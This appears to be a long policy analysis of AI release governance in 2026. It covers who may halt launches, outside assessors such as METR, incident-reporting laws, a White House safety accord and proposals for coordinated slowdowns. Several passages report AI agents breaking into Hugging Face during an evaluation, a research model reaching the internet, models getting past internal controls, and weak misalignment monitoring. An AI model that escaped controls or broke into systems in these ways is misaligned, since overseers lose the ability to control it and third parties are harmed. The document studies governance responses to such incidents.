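2. **No duty without the means.** Anyone who must check the output needs the error rates, enough time per case and the authority to stop the system. Delete or rewrite any duty that fails this test.
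3. **A cap based on the possible harm.** A year's fees may be 1% of the loss. Set a higher limit for serious injury, and none for faults that a party knew about and hid.
4. **Money behind each indemnity.** Ask for proof of assets or insurance, and read the policy's AI exclusions.
5. **Matching terms up the chain.** A vendor that promises to pay for faults in the model should have a similar promise from the model's developer, or enough money to pay alone.
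6. **Notice and a way out.** Set deadlines for reporting incidents and changes to the model. Let the deployer suspend use without a penalty when it finds a danger.
7. **Injured people first.** Name the party that will handle claims and pay promptly, and let the companies divide the cost afterwards. Both sides should preserve their logs, and no confidentiality clause should keep them from an injured person.

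A small clinic may be unable to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still use the list to decide what to do with the product. If the vendor will not disclose the assistant's error rate for children or pay for its own faults, the clinic could use the assistant to book appointments and leave questions about doses to its nurses.

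## Giving someone the power to stop a release

When the clinic assistant's vendor cut its testing from twelve weeks to six, nobody at the company had the power to refuse. Years later, a lawsuit might make the chief executive regret the cut. A company can act sooner by deciding before any launch who may approve a release, who may stop it, and who has the final say if they disagree.

### The seven parts

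| Part | At the clinic assistant's vendor | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named executive answers for each release | The head of clinic products signs for it | The executive has the title but cannot move the date | After an accident, nobody can say who approved the release |
| A safety team works outside the product line | The head of testing reports to a board committee | Product managers control the team's budget or promotions | Objections soften from one draft to the next |
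| The team writes a safety case | It argues from test results that children will not get adult doses | The writers start from the conclusion | The document lists no evidence against release |
| The company fixes its criteria before testing | At most one wrong dose in 1,000 test questions about children | Managers loosen the limit when the product is about to miss it | The limit changes after the first results |
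| Someone has authority to halt | The head of testing can stop the launch alone | Using the power would end a career | People who object soon leave or change jobs |
| An appeal goes to the board | The executive can ask the board to lift the halt | Directors hear only from managers | The minutes record no questions to the safety team |
| The company records every override | The board writes down what it overrode, why and for how long | Managers call an override something else | Test logs contain exceptions that the record lacks |

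The rule for what happens while people disagree matters a lot. If a product goes out unless someone proves it dangerous, cutting a test makes release easier, because any faults the test would have revealed stay hidden. If the product goes out only once the safety team accepts the safety case, cutting a test leaves that case incomplete and delays the launch. The vendor's missing tests on children's doses would have held up the release only under the second rule.

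Someone with the power to stop releases may stop too many. The head of testing takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for patients an earlier release would have helped, so she might block a product that prevents ten injuries for each one it causes. An appeal lets the board weigh the harm a release might cause against the harm it would prevent, provided the launch stays on hold until the board decides.

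Setting criteria in advance is old advice. UK government guidance told developers to set risk thresholds beforehand and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. OpenAI had such thresholds, and on 1 September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks for the first time. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the company's framework still specified no safeguards for that level, though OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached it. New knowledge can justify new criteria, but a company that writes a standard after seeing the model will struggle to show that any model could have failed it.

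### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review before each of the last two stages. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at large scale.

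OpenAI is still working towards safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It has published initial guidelines for them, but accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A reviewer should therefore ask what a safety case leaves open before treating it as proof.

The review before staff use fills a gap, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Limited staff use can also reveal faults that tests miss. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed them, so it paused staff access and used the failures to write new tests.

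A fast switch is useful only if someone orders the stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain says they advised that stopping it "was not required". A 35-second switch would not have helped in June, because the responders saw no need to use it. They needed a rule that stopped the evaluation automatically if an agent did something specified in advance, such as reaching the internet without permission. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reported that OpenAI now has a rule like this for training, which stops jobs if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

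Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot halt a release itself. The company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can halt a release. On safety matters, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

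Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, doubts that the committee can use this power well. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. As of September, every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. If it has no staff of its own, it would learn about a model mainly from the managers who want to release it.

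### Named managers in British banks

Since March 2016, British banks have been subject to the Senior Managers Regime, a scheme of personal responsibility. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulators must now approve each senior manager. Each one has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what.

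If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original plan would have made managers prove they had taken such steps. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, which made the scheme fairer to individuals but harder to enforce.

The bank TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018 closely resembles a hurried software release. TSB moved about five million customers, and many could not get into their accounts. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had planned backwards from a target date. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly managed its main supplier. He could not shift the blame to the supplier,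 because supervising it was his job. But the regime that held him responsible was already in force in 2018, and it had not stopped the launch.

The evidence that the scheme improves behaviour is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the scheme, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have fined few senior managers. In July 2025, the government proposed halving the scheme's administrative burden, partly because approvals were slow.

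An AI company could adopt the statements and the map now without any new law, but it could not recreate a regulator's power to ban someone from the industry. The company would also have to give the named executive control over releases. An executive who signs for releases but cannot delay them is a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they do not control.

### What outside assessors can see

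An internal safety team depends on the company for its pay and information, so some developers now let outsiders check its conclusions. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that this was probably true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

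They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone approving the next model needs to know these reasons as well as the verdict, because a risk that is low because of limited capabilities can rise when the models improve.

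In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue this. The sample was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

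How much access assessors have limits what they can find. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported that Anthropic also began that month to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over their risk analysis.

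Better access led to more redaction in METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessors could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern in a race, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's judgement.

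The withheld details can matter. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

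*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the assessors too. Where secrecy is justified, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to rule on disputed redactions.

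An evaluator's dependence on the company it checks is harder to fix. Dario Amodei compared METR's staff inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the METR staff with such ties.

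An assessor that needs a company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although these ties do not prove bias and METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. In November, OpenAI let in four organisations, including METR, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Having four assessors makes it harder to ignore an awkward finding, but OpenAI controls access for all of them.

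None of these assessors can stop a release. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law has the same weakness. The government would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block the release. The developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline, so a thinly staffed agency would in effect approve any model it didn't finish testing in time. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

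### Staff who speak up

Boards and outside assessors often learn of a dropped test only because an employee tells them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers who left over safety, refused to sign. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, but Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

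Newer rules protect some people who report dangers, and they require companies to report serious incidents themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
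| Protection for staff | Covers employees who assess or manage the gravest risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel | None of its own, but state labour law covers reports of serious public danger | Companies promise not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

The definitions leave large gaps. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage critical risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices a dropped test may have to rely on weaker general laws. It covers only frontier developers, so it doesn't protect the clinic's nurses. Most of the incidents that companies must report under it involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A short reporting deadline achieves little if the company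 can decide that the incident falls outside the definition.

Internal use is another weak point. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state their summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, applies mainly to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who says that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility.

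The EU Code comes closest to the bankers' map. Companies that sign its safety chapter must divide responsibility for severe risks into four roles. A board committee oversees the risk, and the executives who run the work own it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, while internal or outside auditors check that the system works. Each role must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The clinic assistant's vendor would not meet these requirements, because its chief executive both owned the risk and decided how much checking it needed.

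Responsibility for a release has to be assigned to individual people. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the company's EU compliance and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's. A regulator then knows which company to fine, but an investigator still needs to know who could have stopped the release.

### Releases that changed

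The most direct evidence that release authority works is Kolter's sworn testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the safety committee of OpenAI's board had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases and that nobody had pushed back. But Kolter chairs the committee, and outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped anything dangerous without knowing which models were delayed, for how long, and why.

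Company leaders also delay releases voluntarily. Amodei lists the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among safety choices that cost the company money. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if safety was the only reason for the Mythos delay, Anthropic's present leaders wanted it, so it doesn't show that anyone could have overruled them.

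Outside review has affected what companies find and write. While gathering records to share with METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that its own scan of about 141,000 records had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the missed records contained a fourth break-in by one of its models. Anthropic also prepared changes to its February risk report after criticism from METR. Neither case involved a delayed release.

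The new laws haven't been in force long enough to judge, and companies file their incident reports confidentially. California's first annual summary is due in 2027, but it will combine and anonymise the reports, so it may not show whether any of them changed a launch.

A board can learn more from its own records, though a record without halts is hard to interpret. If one release in 20 deserves a halt, there is a 36% chance that none of a company's first 20 releases will deserve one. Over 60 releases, the chance falls below 5%. A new committee that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to, but one that has approved 60 in a row has probably approved at least one it should have stopped.

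The board can test whether the safety team is able to stop a release. It can ask an outside tester to plant a serious fault in a minor update without telling the product or safety teams, and arrange to withdraw the update if nobody else does. If the safety team finds the fault, the board can see whether the launch stops, how long that takes and who tries to restart it.

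## Getting rival developers to slow down together

A developer's board can block a dangerous release, but it cannot keep a rival from launching something similar the next week. In 2026 many people in the industry therefore asked for a slowdown that would bind every leading developer. Such a slowdown would need an agreed limit, a way to check compliance, a penalty for breaking the limit, participation by enough rivals, and permission under competition law. None of the arrangements that companies and the US government tried that year had all five.

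### What a joint slowdown needs

The limit could apply to computing power, to what models can do, or to what companies release. Computing power is probably the easiest to check, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes negotiating with China over how many gigawatts of extra data centres companies may build. But a fixed cap would restrict developers less as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halves each year, the same cap allows four times as much effective training after two years. The cap would also leave less computing power for people who use existing models.

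A limit on capability addresses the danger more directly, but a company may discover only after training that a model exceeds it, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. Compliance with a limit on releases is easy to observe, but such a limit would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. It also leaves companies free to use unreleased models to build better ones.

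People who favour "pacing" AI can mean very different speeds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) until 2040. Dario Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The think tank IFP proposes a form of pacing that might still let AI improve much faster than it does today.

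To check a limit, outsiders would need to see how companies use their computers, but without learning the companies' trade secrets. IFP recommends that government and industry develop this technology together, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Until it exists, a strict international limit would depend heavily on trust.

As with a single company's promise, the penalty has to be large enough to deter a developer that expects to escape detection some of the time, and someone has to be able to collect it. Without a government's help, companies can punish a developer that cheats mainly by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this works only if they notice the cheating quickly.

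An agreement to slow AI development only needs to include the companies that could overtake the others during the slowdown. These companies are also the hardest to recruit, because they gain the most by staying out while the others slow down.

Competition law is a problem because authorities normally treat an agreement between rivals to restrict output as a cartel, and a pact to delay better products could look like one even if its purpose is safety. Amodei has asked the US government to consider waivers that would let American AI companies coordinate on safety standards, according to ABC News. A broad waiver could also protect talks about prices or customers, so any waiver should list the permitted subjects and expire on a fixed date. Companies have less need for a waiver if the government sets the limit by law, because they are then obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

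### Calls for a slower pace

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

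In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

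The petition is good evidence that people inside these companies see themselves in a collective action problem, since the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. The petition is weaker evidence that their employers would accept a limit, because it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

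By September, Amodei thought companies should already be slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to catch up. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

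Amodei's plan combined the competition waivers with two other measures. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American companies slowed down. Altman quickly promised to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but their support did not commit either of them to a limit.

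### How long OpenAI stopped

In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had "shared safety bars". The pauses at his company, OpenAI, show how far one developer will go alone. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

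A leading developer can therefore stop important work alone, at short notice, for about two weeks. In September the developer had a specific fault to repair, which made it easier to decide when to restart. But the two pauses totaled only 25 days, and even Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

OpenAI also kept competing for customers. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented many new products at its developer conference. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman did postpone the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The pauses are evidence that a company can interrupt its research, but not that it could give up months of sales and progress while its rivals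 carried on.

OpenAI also held back a new model that month over safety concerns. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he wants federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

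1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

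The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes them as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This sentence could help prevent developers from shifting blame, because a developer that signed it will look inconsistent if it blames a customer for a flaw in its own model. But it makes nobody responsible for how fast competition makes them go. All six companies could keep every promise and still race as fast as they can, which is why Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged.

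The accord contains no speed limit, penalties, or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord's defenders value the companies' public acceptance of responsibility. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for this, according to Basu. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. A better argument is that the accord's four layers address real failures of 2026. At OpenAI, for instance, early warnings did not reach the right leaders, and a working internal team and board committee might have passed them on. Audits would also produce some of the information needed for a later speed limit. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and the signatories accepted that it might eventually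 make sense to turn the measures into law.

Critics doubt the accord will change much. Deutscher points out that the companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that OpenAI's models had got past such controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that helped design them, or leave its greatest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring her business. Her objection still matters, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

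The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

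These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The first useful evidence will be the auditors' names, what they are allowed to examine and whether they can publish unfavourable findings.

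### Rules that could bind every developer

The US government has already stopped some releases. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, Nolan reported. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

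Unlike the accord, this arrangement has an immediate penalty. But Nolan describes it as having few rules and little transparency, so developers cannot know in advance what would pass. Officials could also be harsher on a company they dislike, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more predictable system, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would look for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers, and with safeguards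 against political favouritism.

Mandatory testing would remove much of the incentive to cut tests short. If two developers both have to pass the same twelve-week test, neither can launch six weeks earlier by doing half of it. They would still race to build the model and start the test first. The rule would also need to cover internal use.

Amodei concedes that legislators can easily choose the wrong requirements. In his experience with Anthropic's policy, a company following a rigid list could put 95% of its effort into requirements that matter little and miss the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can change a law.

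*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a body that is outside the race and does not seek profit. It would help rival developers share computing power, data or research, and charge them a fee for the danger this adds. Sharing speeds up both developers, which leaves less time for safety work. The fee would equal the expected harm from the extra speed, and the body would spend it on alignment research.

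Suppose a joint project is worth $1 billion to two developers, but arranging it themselves would cost $600 million in searching, legal work and checks on each other. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the project raises its probability by 0.004 percentage points, the fee is $400 million. The developers would keep $600 million if they used the body and only $400 million if they didn't, so they would pay the fee voluntarily.

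But if the project raised the probability by 0.007 points, the fee would be $700 million, and the developers would do better to avoid the body. Kapelko would exclude such developers from future deals, which is easier when there are few of them. The fee could also backfire, because some alignment research makes AI systems more capable. In Kapelko's model, if enough of the money funds such research, each new deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. The scheme exists only as a mathematical model, and nobody knows the probabilities needed to set the fee.

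| Requirement | OpenAI's September pause | White House accord | Aviation-style testing | Fee on joint projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training of the most capable models for 11 days | None | No release of models with unacceptable risks | None, but extra speed costs more |
| Check | OpenAI checked itself | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Government or authorised testers | The body sees the deals it arranges |
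| Penalty | None | None | A blocked or reversed release | The fee, and exclusion for avoiding it |
| Coverage | One company | Six American companies | All developers above the threshold where the law applies | Volunteers |
| Competition law | No agreement with rivals | Low risk while companies discuss only safety standards | Low risk, because the government sets the rule | Higher risk, because rivals share resources |

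### China and open-weight models

American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give the lead to China. They also worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these are catching up to the leaders, according to Axios.

A country that slows down alone can gain only about as much time as its lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind and American developers halve their speed, the Chinese developers catch up in a year. The Americans make six months of progress in that year, so they gain six months for safety work. They would gain more if the Chinese developers depend on copying them, since the Chinese developers would then slow down too. But gaining a year or two would probably require China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

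In June 2026, Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition, share chips within it and deny them to adversaries. By September he also wanted talks with authoritarian governments about slowing down. IFP proposes tightening chip controls while using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Chip controls give the United States something to bargain with, but they may also convince China that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

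Some experts suggest a deal like a nuclear arms treaty, in which each side accepts limits and inspections. Self-interest would be enough to sustain such a deal if each government feared losing control of its own AI more than it feared slowing down. The deal would still need verification tools that do not yet exist.

Limits on releases are especially weak for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An agreement would have to cover training or the decision to publish. It could not undo earlier releases, but slowing frontier development would give hospitals, banks and governments more time to prepare for what the next models can do.

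### Delayed benefits and protected leaders

Slowing down could delay cures and economic growth. Amodei takes this concern seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that postponing treatments by a year would lead to 500,000 more deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. That would depend on how developers used the time, and Barez says the industry still has to work out what to do during a pause.

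IFP replies that a slowdown can target the riskiest work. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, developers would move people and computing power from it to safety work or new uses of existing models. Patients could then benefit sooner from what AI can already do. This reduces the harm from a slowdown but does not remove it, since some cures may need models that do not exist yet.

Another objection is that market leaders could use safety rules against their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Desai warns that expensive audits can also keep small companies out of the market.

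Amodei's proposal partly addresses this, because a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies and put the heaviest duties on developers like his own. His motive also does not settle whether the rule is good. But the threshold could hold back a newcomer that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the rules themselves, publishing the test criteria and paying for tests of new entrants. A leading developer has a stronger claim to be acting for safety if it would support a limit even when that limit allowed rivals to catch up.

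### A president who wants speed

Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI, and he backed more data centres on the same day he signed the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. His position matters because a competition waiver and an agreement with China would both need his administration's cooperation, and he can veto any new federal bill.

His officials delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI when they thought the danger was serious, so his position is less fixed than it sounds. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Doing so would make the audits compulsory, but it would not slow anyone down unless the government also added a limit. Even without his support, companies can delay their models, let in outside evaluators and make conditional promises to match their rivals' safeguards.
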